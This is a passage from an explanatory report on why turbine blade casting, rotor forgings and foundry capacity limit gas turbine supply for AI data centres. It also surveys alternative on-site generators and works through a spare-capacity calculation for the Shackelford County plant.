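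**Heat treatment** evens out the alloy's composition and gives the gamma-prime particles the right size. The foundry first heats the blade close to its melting point to dissolve the coarse particles from casting. It then cools the blade at a controlled rate and holds it at a lower temperature while fine particles form. Angel and Basak put the whole treatment at about 22 hours, but for one rhenium-rich alloy the first stage alone took up to 45 hours. Too much heat can melt parts of the blade, and cooling too slowly leaves the particles too coarse.

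**Inspection** takes several methods because each finds different faults. Etching the surface with acid makes the grains visible. X-rays show the direction of the crystal and any core left inside, and ultrasound measures the thickness of the walls. The EPRI experts told POWER that quality problems sometimes emerge when supply chains are stretched and often become evident only after the parts enter service. EPRI has found some of these problems earlier with resonance testing, in which engineers make a part vibrate and look for unusual frequencies.

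**Machining** gives the root its exact shape, so that it fits the slot in the turbine's disc and spreads the centrifugal load evenly. Grinding can again leave strain in the surface.

**Cooling holes** connect the internal passages to the outside of the blade. Air from the compressor enters through the root, absorbs heat as it flows through the passages, and leaves through the holes to form a cooler film over the surface. If the core has shifted, a hole in the planned position may miss its passage or damage the wall behind it.

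Air used to cool the blades is not available for combustion, so designers try to use less of it. *Investment Casting Innovations for Aerospace and Beyond* (McGrath and Mueller, 2025) describes newer blades with several internal walls, which direct air to the hottest parts of the blade. These designs use less air but require more complicated cores.

Workers coat the blade last. They roughen the surface with grit, then apply a metal layer that resists oxidation and a layer of zirconia ceramic that keeps heat out. In service, a thin oxide film grows between the two layers. If the ceramic flakes off, the metal beneath gets hotter and creeps faster. Coating material can also clog the cooling holes.

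According to Angel and Basak, a set of 40 single-crystal blades costs more than $600,000, or $15,000 each, and takes 60 to 90 weeks to produce. The furnace, core removal and heat treatment take only days. Much of the rest is probably tooling, trial castings and waiting between steps, so a repeat order for an established blade should be faster than the first.

### Why power-station blades are harder to cast

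Aircraft engine makers were the first to use single-crystal blades, and foundries mastered these before trying to make much larger ones for power stations. *Advanced Manufacturing Technology for Single Crystal IGT Components* (Price, Henne and Yang, 2000) puts land-based blades at two to three times the size of aircraft blades and five to ten times the weight.

A longer blade takes longer to cast. *Directional solidification of large superalloy castings with radiation and liquid-metal cooling* (2004) reports lowering large castings at 2.5 mm a minute with conventional cooling. At that speed, a 150 mm casting would take an hour, and the 750 mm mould that Gigliotti and colleagues used for a power-station blade would take five. The core has to withstand the hot metal for all that time, and the metal has longer to react with the mould.

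Larger blades also have weaker thermal gradients. The gradient is the change in temperature per centimetre of metal near the freezing boundary, and the cooling rate is the gradient multiplied by the boundary's speed. A blade twice as large in every dimension has eight times the metal but only four times the surface, so twice as much heat has to escape through each square centimetre. The cold plate at the bottom also helps less as the boundary moves away from it, because superalloys conduct heat poorly.

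Gigliotti and colleagues measured the effect of thickness in a stepped block that widened from 15 to 85 mm. In one casting, the estimated gradient fell from 9.4°C per centimetre in the first section to 2.5°C in the thickest. Freckles appeared in only one of the four castings for which they published gradients, the one with the lowest gradient (about 0.7°C per centimetre in its thickest section).

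Foundries can increase the temperature gradient by lowering the mould into a bath of liquid tin or aluminium. In *Improved Quality and Economics of Investment Castings by Liquid Metal Cooling*, Lohmüller, Eßer and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the gradient in large turbine blades. The 2004 experiments reached speeds of up to 8.5 mm a minute, which would cut the time needed for the 750 mm mould from five hours to about an hour and a half.

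Despite these results, liquid-metal cooling was still uncommon in industry when Angel and Basak wrote their review in 2020. The equipment is expensive, and the sudden cooling can crack the mould and let the liquid metal contaminate the blade. Stronger cooling also draws heat out through the sides, which makes the crystal more likely to grow sideways. It doesn't prevent stray grains at the platform edges, which already cool too fast.

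Making more blades with a larger conventional furnace is not easy either. Foundries arrange small blades in a circle inside the furnace, with heaters around the outside. The side of each blade facing the centre gets less heat in the hot chamber and loses less in the cold one. Ma explains that this unevenness increases with the size of the furnace, so quality falls and output rises less than expected. In a pilot furnace with a straight row of moulds and heaters on both sides, 6% of samples had stray grains, compared with 49% in a conventional furnace.

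### How losses multiply

Price and colleagues put the casting yield, the share of blades that pass the casting step, at more than 95% for fully developed single-crystal aircraft blades. In the case study in *On the Fabrication of Metallic Single Crystal Turbine Blades*, about 10% of aircraft blades are scrapped as defective before use. The two figures are consistent if the steps after casting lose about another 5%.

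Size alone could reduce the yield. In a simple model, every kilogram of metal has the same chance of a serious defect. If 95% of aircraft blades pass, then 77% (0.95^5) of blades with five times as much metal would pass, and 60% of blades with ten times as much. Weaker thermal gradients would reduce the yield further, while better process control would raise it.

The yield also depends on which defects the turbine maker accepts. Price and Mueller thought grain defects were very difficult to eliminate from large blades in some alloys, so their programme tested how much each kind of defect weakened the metal. A manufacturer that knows a small defect is harmless can keep a blade it would otherwise scrap.

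The table shows a batch of large blades at each step of production. Gigliotti and colleagues assumed the 75% for cores when estimating costs. The 77% for casting comes from the model above, and the 95% for each of the other steps is an assumption for this example. The last column shows the effect of raising the casting yield to that of aircraft blades.

| Step | Yield | Parts started for 100 finished blades | Parts started if casting yield is 95% |
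|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 75% | 202 | 164 |
| Wax pattern and shell | 95% | 152 | 123 |
| Casting | 77% | 144 | 117 |
| Core removal and heat treatment | 95% | 111 | 111 |
| Machining, holes and coating | 95% | 105 | 105 |

Only half of the cores end up in a finished blade, although no single step loses more than a quarter of its parts. A faulty core is the cheapest loss, at an estimated $94 in the late 1990s, excluding equipment. A blade that fails after coating wastes a core, a mould, several hours in the furnace and all the work that followed.

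Foundries generally process large blades one at a time, and each takes five hours. The 44 castings that never become finished blades would therefore use 220 hours of furnace time. At 3 kg each, they would also contain about 130 kg of alloy. The aircraft case study assumes that only 20% of scrapped blade material can be recovered at the desired quality. Raising the casting yield from 77% to 95% would produce 23% more finished blades from the same furnaces.

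## Who casts turbine blades, and why output rises slowly

Four companies cast most of the blades and vanes for Western gas turbines: Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters. They also supply jet engine makers, according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Some turbine makers can cast parts themselves, but Musk describes their capacity as small. They have shipped turbines without blades, which suggests he is right.

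### Howmet and its rivals

Howmet and Precision Castparts, which is owned by Berkshire Hathaway, dominate single-crystal casting. A former Precision Castparts manager told In Practise, which publishes interviews with industry executives, that the two probably have at least 80% of that market.

Howmet probably has about 40% of the wider market. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Is Coming For A $10B Market, Says Jefferies* reports Jefferies' estimate that engine parts for aircraft and gas turbines brought in about $10 billion in 2025. Howmet's engine division sold almost $3.2 billion in the first nine months of that year (Howmet Aerospace, 2025), or $4.2 billion at a yearly rate. The 40% figure is rough because the division and Jefferies' market may not cover quite the same products.

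Gas turbines provide about 11% of Howmet's revenue and 40% of Doncasters', according to iDNES.cz's *Musk chce vstoupit do plynové energetiky. SpaceX má vyrábět díly pro turbíny* (2026). An 11% share would mean Howmet sells roughly $300 million of gas turbine parts a quarter. The table uses results from Howmet Aerospace (2026), with 2025 spending from AlphaStreet's transcript of an investor call and 2025 share repurchases from Alpha Spread's summary of the same call.

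| Howmet | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine sales, third quarter | — | — | +45% |
| All sales, third quarter | $2,089 million | $2,703 million | +29% |
| Engine division's profit margin before depreciation, third quarter | 33.3% | 39.1% | +5.8 points |
| Capital spending, third quarter | $108 million | $147 million | +36% |
| Capital spending, first nine months | $330 million | $345 million | +5% |
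| Share repurchases, January to October | $600 million | $1,100 million | +83% |

Howmet's gas turbine sales grew by almost the same percentage in one year as GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output in four. Some of that growth came from spare parts, and some may have come from higher prices. If Howmet charged 10–20% more than a year earlier, as GE Vernova does on its new contracts, the volume of parts it sold rose by only 21–32%. Howmet also reported an unspecified gain in market share, so the total supply of blades probably grew more slowly than Howmet's own output.

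Howmet has only recently started to invest much more. Its capital spending barely rose over the first nine months of 2026, and it spent three times as much buying back shares. About 70% of its 2025 investment went to the engine division, and it was building five plants, including a large one in Michigan for aircraft engine parts. The engine division added about 1,000 staff between April and September 2026. Howmet says customers keep raising their forecasts of the number of gas turbine parts they will need, and it expects its investment to stay high beyond 2027.

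### Jet engines and replacement blades

A foundry has to fit power-station blades around its other work. Howmet's sales for commercial aircraft rose 32% in the third quarter, and those for military aircraft rose 10%. Both figures include spares and parts for new engines. Airlines need more spares because long waits for new aircraft mean they keep old ones flying. Howmet also expects to supply more spares for military aircraft, and probably parts for additional fighters of older designs.

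Aviation was short of engines before data centres began buying turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX starts in-house turbine blade manufacturing to boost gas-powered generator output*. The foundries would therefore be busy even without AI.

Some furnaces cannot switch between the two markets, because power-station blades need much larger moulds. But both kinds of blade need skilled core makers, heat treatment and inspection, and a company must split its budget for new lines between them. Competition is most direct for aeroderivative turbines, which share many parts with aircraft engines. EPRI's experts told POWER that this is why these turbines have backlogs much like those of larger machines.

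Older power stations also need new blades, and many turbines installed around 2000 are now due for major overhauls. In *Gas turbines the unsung kingmakers*, abhayterminal estimates that the gas plants built in the United States between 1990 and 2005 total about 260 GW. Part of that capacity is steam turbines. If 180 GW is gas turbines and each needs a new set of hot-section blades every eight years, owners would buy enough blades each year for 22 GW of turbines, about a third of what the world's factories need for new machines.

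That estimate is rough because some of the plants have closed, others run for only a few hundred hours a year, and older designs use fewer single-crystal parts. But owners of working plants can be as determined to get blades as data centre developers are, because a turbine with a cracked blade may earn nothing until a replacement arrives.

### What a new casting line needs

Foundries are harder to expand than machine shops, which can add machines, or assembly halls, which can add workers. To raise output, a foundry needs more furnaces, core and mould production, and heat treatment, all of which are expensive and slow to install, according to Greenwich GP's *Why Casting Is the Hidden Bottleneck in Aerospace & Defense* (2026). If a foundry expands only one of these, the next step becomes the bottleneck.

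| Requirement | Time |
|---|---|
| Vacuum furnaces | more than two years for delivery |
| Trained staff | several months |
| Tooling, trial castings and a first set of blades | 60–90 weeks |
| Approval by the turbine maker | depends on the maker, the supplier and the part |
| A completely new operation | at least four years |

The times for furnaces and staff come from Nigel Chiang, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, whom iDNES.cz cites from The Wall Street Journal. Angel and Basak give 60–90 weeks for a set of single-crystal blades. A newcomer that waited two years for its furnaces, spent three months installing them and training staff, and then made its first set of blades would need about three and a half to four years. It could save time by making the tooling while the furnaces were on order, but it would still need the turbine maker's approval, so four years is a realistic estimate. An established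 foundry can move experienced staff to a new line, but it still has to wait for furnaces.

#### Tooling and trial castings

Every blade design needs its own metal dies for the core and the wax pattern. The foundry then has to find a withdrawal speed, mould temperature and shell thickness that produce sound castings of that shape. It casts a few blades, cuts some open, adjusts the process and tries again.

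Chiang expects a new line to scrap more than half its blades for a long time. A newcomer cannot learn the process by taking apart a competitor's blade, because the core and the wax pattern are gone from the finished part. The blade shows where the cooling passages run, but not how the foundry kept the core from moving.

#### Qualification

Before a turbine maker accepts blades from a new supplier, it must qualify them, which means checking that they will last as long as the old ones. Engineers measure the blades, examine the crystal and test samples of the metal under load. They usually approve a particular casting process, so a foundry that later changes its furnace or core material may need a new approval.

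Engineers can shorten creep tests by running them at a higher temperature. In the Larson–Miller example, metal that lasts 25,000 hours at 1,200 K would fail after about 330 hours, or two weeks, at 1,300 K. Other kinds of damage, such as corrosion and the flaking of coatings, are harder to speed up. Before it fills a whole row with the blades, a turbine maker may want to watch a few in a working machine, which can take a year or more.

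EPRI's experts say that single-crystal blades are among the hardest parts to qualify. Each turbine maker also has its own designs, so a foundry approved to cast a GE Vernova blade cannot sell that blade to Siemens Energy. To supply Siemens Energy, it has to start again with new tooling.

#### Raw materials

Materials seem to be a smaller problem than furnaces or skill. EPRI's experts say materials are generally available but have become more expensive. Makers of lithium-ion batteries, for example, now strongly influence the price of cobalt, which power and aerospace companies once dominated. The Wall Street Journal, by contrast, lists limited supplies of nickel and cobalt among the obstacles to expansion. Both could prove right if foundries grow quickly enough to need much more metal.

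### Why casters want contracts first

Suppose a casting company spends $100 million on a new line that takes three years to set up and then earns $20 million a year at full capacity. If the company ordered the line at the end of 2026, it would break even at the end of 2034. GE Vernova expects to be sold out only through 2032, and many of its reservations are not yet firm orders.

If orders fell by half in the fifth year, earnings would fall by more than half, because the furnaces, the building and most of the skilled staff would cost the same. The company could not easily use the line for anything else. A long-term contract with a minimum purchase, or an advance payment, passes some of this risk to the turbine maker, which already holds deposits from its own customers. Howmet told investors in 2025 that customer contracts backed its investments.

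Berkshire Hathaway wrote down the value of Precision Castparts by about $10 billion in 2020, after the pandemic cut aircraft production. Business Report cites such losses as a reason for the casting industry's caution and says the main risk now is overbuilding for AI.

But casters also profit from the shortage. Howmet's engine division earned 39 cents before depreciation, interest and tax on each dollar of sales, six cents more than a year earlier. Howmet also bought back shares, so it could afford to invest more. Turbine makers who want blades sooner may have to guarantee purchases far beyond their current order books, or pay for the casters' furnaces.

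### Are blades the limiting factor?

Musk said in Patel's *Elon Musk* in February 2026 that blades and vanes limit turbine production, that every other part is available 12 to 18 months sooner, and that only three companies in the world cast them.

His count of three is about right for single-crystal parts, and the former Precision Castparts manager also said that three companies do most of this work. Three is too low for blades and vanes overall. The Wall Street Journal and Jefferies both name four companies, and Webull lists a fifth, Chromalloy, which advertises castings for industrial turbines. The difference matters little to a buyer if two suppliers hold 80% of the market for the hardest parts. TechCrunch, which Webull cites, found that all the main casters were at capacity.

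EPRI's experts support Musk's main point about blades, but they rank rotor forgings as an equally important bottleneck. The rotor consists of the heavy shaft and discs that carry the blades. To make a large disc, workers heat a block of metal and squeeze it in a press that can exert tens of thousands of tons of force. Forging breaks up coarse grains and closes small voids that could otherwise grow into cracks and burst the disc at full speed.

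Few companies own presses of this size. dylanmorri's blog *Turbine Tuesday* names three owners of the largest presses and reports two-year queues for big rotor discs, not counting time for tooling and tests. Two of the three are Howmet and Wyman-Gordon, a Berkshire Hathaway company, so the owners of the two leading blade casters also control much of the forging capacity. EPRI's experts warn that a turbine maker may gain little by adding a forging supplier, because that supplier probably already works for other turbine makers.

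Howmet sold a disc-forging plant in Savannah in 2026 and described the business as lower-margin. That is a little surprising if forged discs are as scarce as blades, although the plant may not have made discs for large power-station turbines.

Slow rotor deliveries could sharply reduce the time saved by casting blades faster. Suppose a turbine's blades arrive in month 48, its rotor in month 40 and everything else by month 30. Getting the blades 18 months sooner would bring the turbine forward by only eight months, because the factory would still have to wait for the rotor.

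No independent evidence supports Musk's figure of 12 to 18 months. Blades do sometimes come last, as manufacturers have shipped some turbines without them, but they have also shipped some without rotors. EPRI's experts were describing large turbines, whereas Musk's companies have mostly used smaller ones. xAI had installed 59 turbines at Colossus 2 by the summer of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Asianet Newsable. Small rotor discs are easier to forge, so blades may well be the last part to arrive for machines like his. For the largest turbines, it is safer to treat both blades and rotors as bottlenecks.

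### SpaceX's foundry

Musk said in February that SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to cast blades and vanes themselves. On 29 August he confirmed that SpaceX would, and claimed this could bring gas turbines online up to 18 months sooner. He did not announce a foundry for Tesla. Mint's *SpaceX to set up Turbine Blade Foundry in Texas* (2026) places the SpaceX site in Bastrop, near Austin, where the company bought about 830 acres between March and June. By the start of September, SpaceX had given no completion date and state environmental filings were still pending.

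SpaceX has some relevant experience. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, notes that pump castings for SpaceX's Raptor rocket engines use the same alloys and furnaces as turbine blades, so one foundry could serve both businesses. But a rocket engine runs for minutes at a time, while a power-station blade has to resist creep for years.

A high scrap rate would also hurt SpaceX less than a company that sells blades. At Angel and Basak's price, a set of 40 small single-crystal blades costs $600,000. If SpaceX had to cast two blades to get each good one, doubling the price, 100 sets would cost an extra $60 million. An idle site like Colossus 2 loses about $20 million a day, so opening one three days earlier would cover the extra cost, but SpaceX would still have to make enough good blades, which is the main difficulty.

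Jefferies expects the first turbine products from SpaceX's foundry in about four years, around autumn 2030. A large turbine ordered at the end of 2026 should arrive in 2030 or 2031, so the foundry would do little for machines already on order. It could help with later orders and replacement blades if the shortage lasts that long.

SpaceX would also need a turbine maker's cooperation, both to get the blade designs and because an owner who fits unapproved blades could lose the manufacturer's warranty. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Blade Plan Knocks Howmet As HWM Suffers Steepest Slide* reports Deutsche Bank's suggestion that SpaceX could partner with an existing caster such as Howmet or Precision Castparts. A partnership would give SpaceX access to a working casting process and might save years.

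Howmet's shares fell 7.5% on the first trading day after Musk's announcement. Bernstein, another investment firm, thought the fall was too large because it expects SpaceX to cast parts for its own power plants rather than to sell. Even so, a large buyer that made its own blades would leave more of Howmet's capacity for other buyers.

### Ways to get more from existing foundries

In October 2026 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee, announced a report on how to relieve the turbine shortage. The report followed a spring workshop that the three large turbine makers helped to organise and about 70 people attended. The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes the workshop's chairman, Edgar Lara-Curzio, as saying that the industry has "an immediate need for technologies that improve yields" until the country has more factories.

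| Remedy | What it could save | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Better casting yields | Furnace time and metal | In production, with room to improve on large blades |
| Repair and re-use of blades | New castings for old turbines | In production |
| 3D-printed tooling | Time before the first trial castings | Recommended by the workshop |
| 3D-printed hot-section blades | Casting itself | Engine tests |
| Large parts from printed moulds and metal powder | Large castings and forgings | Research |

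Foundries can raise output without new furnaces by improving yields. They have the most to gain on new designs and on large blades, where matching the yield of mature aircraft blades could raise output by nearly a quarter.

Repairing worn blades can also help soon. Workers strip the old coating, fill cracks by welding or brazing, rebuild the worn tip, and then heat-treat and recoat the blade. Welding a single-crystal blade is difficult because the melted metal can solidify as new grains, so blades with the worst cracks still have to be replaced with new castings. EPRI's experts say that late deliveries have already led owners to put more effort into repair and re-use.

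In the earlier estimate, owners of older American turbines bought enough new blades each year for 22 GW of machines. If repair doubled the life of half those blades, the owners would need a quarter fewer, leaving enough castings for 5 or 6 GW of other turbines. The actual gain would be smaller because many owners already repair their blades and a foundry cannot always use the freed capacity for a different design.

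3D printing may be more useful for tooling than for the blades. A printer can make a core or a pattern directly from a computer file, so engineers can try several designs before they pay for a metal die. This could cut months from developing a new blade. It would help less with an established blade, because its dies already exist.

Printing a blade in metal avoids the core, the wax and the mould. In the usual method, a laser melts fine metal powder one layer at a time, which makes complicated cooling passages easy to form. But the metal normally solidifies as many small grains, so it creeps faster than a single crystal. Boom, a company developing a supersonic airliner, prints high-pressure turbine blades for engine tests but won't use them in the final engine, according to a company statement quoted on Hacker News.

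For larger parts, Oak Ridge has worked on printing a hollow metal vessel in the part's shape. Workers would fill it with metal powder and compress it at high temperature until the powder became solid. *ORNL continues research into making large format metal parts* describes the method as research, and any turbine part made this way would still have to pass qualification.

The workshop also listed shortages of people who can cast, coat and repair blades, and proposed apprenticeships and partnerships with universities, which would take years to produce experienced staff. Plant owners can get more power sooner by upgrading the turbines they already run. One method, inlet fogging, sprays a fine mist into the air intake, which cools the air and restores some of the power a turbine loses on hot days. EPRI and the National Energy Technology Laboratory are studying combinations of upgrades that might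 raise output by 10% or more.

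## Generating power on site without large turbines

A developer who can't wait for a large gas turbine can install many smaller generators at the data centre instead, and some kinds contain no turbine blades. These smaller generators usually burn more fuel than a combined-cycle plant and need more maintenance, but they can arrive years earlier.

Some of these sites have no grid connection. Others use bridge power, which means they open on their own generators, connect to the grid when the utility is ready, and keep the generators as backup. xAI did this at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre. *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey by Thomas, the head of the data company Cleanview, reports that Meta plans to run a site in El Paso off the grid for five years on 813 gas generators of 450 kW each.

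### The substitutes compared

Most figures in the table come from two SemiAnalysis reports, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) and *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Delivery times are from the end of 2025 unless the text below gives a later date. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

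| Generator | Unit size | Delivery | Efficiency | Cost per kW | New single-crystal blades? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | about 39% | $1,700–2,000 | Yes | Queue for new machines |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | lower | $1,500–1,800 | In some models | Queue, slower start |
| Converted jet engine | about 50 MW | about 15 months | similar to aeroderivative | — | Only as replacements | Doubts about continuous use |
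| Gas engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months | about 40% | $1,700–2,000 | No | Constant servicing |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | under a year for one order | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 | No | Price, short-lived stacks |
| Used turbine | any | under 12 months | as when new, less wear | $430–1,700, machine only | Only as replacements | Unknown history |
| Solar with batteries | any | — | no fuel | — | No | Land, long cloudy spells |

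Aeroderivative turbines are the closest substitute for a large turbine. Crews can install one in two to four weeks, and it reaches full output within ten minutes of a cold start. But Holbrook and colleagues report that by September 2026 the first open delivery slots had moved past 2030. A dealer told Reuters that even new 14.5 MW turbines would take five years to deliver. Few new buyers could get turbines as quickly as the table shows.

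PROENERGY avoids part of the queue by overhauling engine cores from old Boeing 747s and building them into 50 MW generators. The overhaul may still need some new blades, but far fewer than a new turbine. In April 2026 the data centre developer Crusoe ordered 13 of the generators for delivery by summer 2027 (PROENERGY, 2026). Thomas cites a government estimate that engines from retired military aircraft could provide up to 40 GW, although most have been out of service for more than a decade and their condition is unclear.

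A reciprocating gas engine works like a car engine. Gas burns in a cylinder and pushes a piston, which turns a shaft that drives a generator. The gas burns in short bursts, so the metal stays much cooler than a turbine blade in a constant stream of hot gas. Pandey and colleagues put the working temperature at 600–700°C. A few parts, such as those in the turbocharger, still need nickel or cobalt alloys, but manufacturers can make the rest from ordinary iron, steel and aluminium.

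Engine makers can therefore expand without waiting for the blade foundries. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines in Austria, plans to grow from making 3.5 GW of engines a year in 2025 to about 10 GW in 2030. Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, told Reuters that it had booked about 3 GW of orders from American data centres since the spring of 2025. In December 2026, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) reported another order, for very small engines. ERock, also known as Enchanted Rock, builds units of about half a megawatt, so a 486 MW campus would need around a thousand.

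The table's efficiency figure for engines is an estimate based on a gas contract. Holbrook and colleagues say 150 million cubic feet of gas a day would run about 750 MW of engines at one Texas campus, which implies an efficiency of roughly 40%. That is well below the efficiency of a combined-cycle plant but about the same as that of a single aeroderivative turbine.

Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. In Bloom Energy's design, oxygen from the air picks up electrons and passes through a hot ceramic layer as ions. On the other side, the ions combine with hydrogen from the gas, which releases the electrons into a circuit and leaves water and carbon dioxide. Fuel cells are nearly as efficient as a combined-cycle plant and emit very little of the pollution that air permits limit. But the ceramic stacks last only five or six years, and Bloom's factories could make 1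 GW a year in mid-2026, with a target of 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Even at the higher rate, one 2.45 GW project in New Mexico would take more than a year of output.

### The market for used turbines

An equipment buyer told Reuters that well-maintained used turbines sell for $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt and refurbished ones for about $1.3 million. Small machines can be much cheaper. Two used 14.5 MW turbines recently sold for a total of $12.5 million, or $430,000 per megawatt, about a third of the price of new ones.

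Some "used" equipment has never run. Thomas reports that Fermi America, a Texas developer, bought six Siemens turbines, still in their crates, that another project no longer needed, and three older turbines from an industrial site in New Jersey.

Buyers also sell each other places in the factory queue. In the clearest public example that Holbrook and colleagues found, a buyer paid 16% above the original turbine price for someone else's slot, or 46% with all costs included. They confirm that some buyers have paid deposits, mostly to GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, without having a data centre to supply, and that some of these buyers have profited from reselling their slots.

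This market is too small to end the shortage. Noor Qureshi, an analyst at Enverus Intelligence Research, told Reuters that there is little spare equipment to buy. Reselling a slot gets one project power sooner but does not increase the world's supply of turbines.

### Solar panels and batteries

Since June 2025, Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data centre in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of old car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, with the grid as backup. That rate would mean about 70 hours without power a year, compared with about six for the average American grid connection.

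The same design would need a great deal of land at the scale of a large AI site. If the panels average a quarter of their rated output, 12 MW of panels can support a constant 3 MW load, and the batteries can carry that load for 21 hours. A site drawing a constant gigawatt would need about 4 GW of panels and 21 GWh of batteries. At a typical six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 24,000 acres. Several cloudy days in a row would still empty the batteries.

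Large projects have mostly used solar as a supplement. GW Ranch in Texas plans 7.65 GW of gas generation, 1.8 GW of batteries and only 750 MW of solar (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Google is going further at its Meitner site in the Texas Panhandle, which will combine more than 1 GW of wind, solar, batteries and gas (Sonal Patel, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*, 2026).

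Solar and batteries may be more useful to data centres that want a grid connection. pv magazine's *Can solar and energy storage plug the gas leak?* (2026) quotes the head of the power company NextEra as saying that customers who bring solar and batteries can connect to the grid and start work before their gas turbines arrive.

### How many orders have become working plants

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site generators to power AI, including about 20 GW from April to June 2026. They expect only about 3 GW of IT load in the United States to run on on-site power by the end of the year.

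Cleanview's project data support the second number better than the first. Thomas found 59 American data centres planning about 90 GW of their own generation, up from 46 sites and 56 GW in Cleanview's earlier edition of *Bypassing the Grid*.

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Power plant under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
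| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Thomas could link only about 27 GW to particular manufacturers, largely through permits. That is just over a third of the orders SemiAnalysis counted. Timing explains some of the gap, because developers often order machines before they get a permit, and Thomas's data stop in May. But Jefferies estimates American data centres' demand for gas turbines at nearly 17 GW for all of 2026, so 20 GW of orders in one quarter looks high even with engines and fuel cells included.

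SemiAnalysis sells its order data to companies and investors in this industry, and readers can't check its total project by project from the charts it publishes. It also predicted the growth of on-site gas early, so it has an interest in being proved right. Cleanview sells data too, but it publishes a list of projects and dates its satellite images. The 75 GW figure is best read as a well-informed estimate of what manufacturers have sold, and buyers may never install some of that equipment.

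A binding order can outlast the project it was for. Thomas lists a Crusoe campus in Wyoming, with 900 MW of fuel cells, among the sites that could add power in 2027. Collins reported in June that Crusoe had halted its Wyoming data centre after failing to win customers, including Google (*Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*, 2026). But in September Holbrook and colleagues still described Google as planning to deploy 900 MW of fuel cells in the state.

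The two forecasts for the end of 2026 give similar figures, but Thomas's is for generating capacity and SemiAnalysis's is for IT load. Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW. At 1.5 MW of generators per megawatt of IT load, that would support only about 2 GW of IT load, a third less than SemiAnalysis expects. For the end of 2027 he expects 5 to 13 GW, depending on how many projects run late.

### The Shackelford County plant

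The largest engine-powered data centre with a permit is a campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. It will have 1.4 GW of IT load. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the energy company VoltaGrid is to supply it with more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each, for a total of over 2.1 GW.

Other figures for the plant are higher. SemiAnalysis gave 2.3 GW in 2025, and a permit issued in November 2026 allows up to 620 engines and 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. VoltaGrid may install fewer engines than the permit allows. Its earlier permit covered only 210 engines and 709 MW, which makes it unlikely that much of the campus will be running by the end of 2026.

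Pandey and colleagues size this plant at 1.4 to 1.5 times the IT load to cover peak cooling and losses, then add another 10–17% for spare engines. At 1.4 times the IT load, the plant has to deliver 1,960 MW.

#### How many spares does a plant need?

Suppose each machine is available 95% of the time and out for repairs or servicing the rest, independently of the others. If the load needs *m* machines and the owner installs *n*, the chance that enough of them are available follows the binomial formula:

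P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.95^k × 0.05^(n − k), summed from k = m to k = n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* working machines out of *n*. If the load needs five 400 MW turbines and the owner installs six, the plant can carry the full load when no more than one is out. If each turbine has a 95% chance of working, the chance of this is 0.95^6 + 6 × 0.05 × 0.95^5, or 96.7%. A seventh turbine raises it to 99.6% and an eighth to 99.96%.

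The table shows how many machines it takes to supply 1,960 MW at least 99.9% of the time, which allows just under nine hours of shortage a year.

| Machine | Needed for the load | Installed | Total capacity | Excess over the load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 MW engine | 462 | 503 | 2,138 MW | 9% |
| 50 MW aeroderivative | 40 | 48 | 2,400 MW | 22% |
| 400 MW turbine | 5 | 8 | 3,200 MW | 63% |

Small engines need less spare capacity because the share out of service at any time stays close to 5%, while with only eight turbines, two or three can easily be out together. The result for engines is close to the "over 500" at Shackelford, which suggests VoltaGrid's designers made similar assumptions.

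The number of machines needed depends heavily on the availability of each one. At 98% availability, 20 spare engines would be enough instead of 41, and seven large turbines instead of eight. The first phase at Shackelford was to have 197 engines for the load and 13 in reserve, according to Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*. At least 197 of those 210 engines would be ready only 83% of the time at 95% availability, but about 99.99% of the time at 98%. VoltaGrid presumably expects its engines to do better than 95%, or the site to run below its peak load most of the time.

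Some failures would stop many engines at once. A loss of gas pressure would stop every engine, however many spares there were, and a fault in shared switchgear could stop dozens. VoltaGrid's plan divides the plant into power blocks and includes diesel generators to restart a block after a blackout, according to the *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*, a notice from the Texas environmental regulator, TCEQ.

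In practice, few owners would buy eight large turbines to run five. They could use smaller generators, batteries or a grid connection instead of the three spares. Some combine whatever equipment they can get. Meta's 200 MW plant near Columbus, Ohio, has 15 turbines of three types and 15 engines, with a total capacity of 306 MW.

### What is hard without a grid

Alternating current in North America reverses direction in a cycle that repeats 60 times a second, or at 60 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. If it drifts too far from 60 Hz, protective equipment disconnects machines to prevent damage.

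For the first moments after a sudden change, the only thing that limits the drift is the energy in the spinning parts of the generators, which engineers call inertia. The frequency starts to change at this rate:

Hz per second = 60 × power imbalance / (2 × stored energy)

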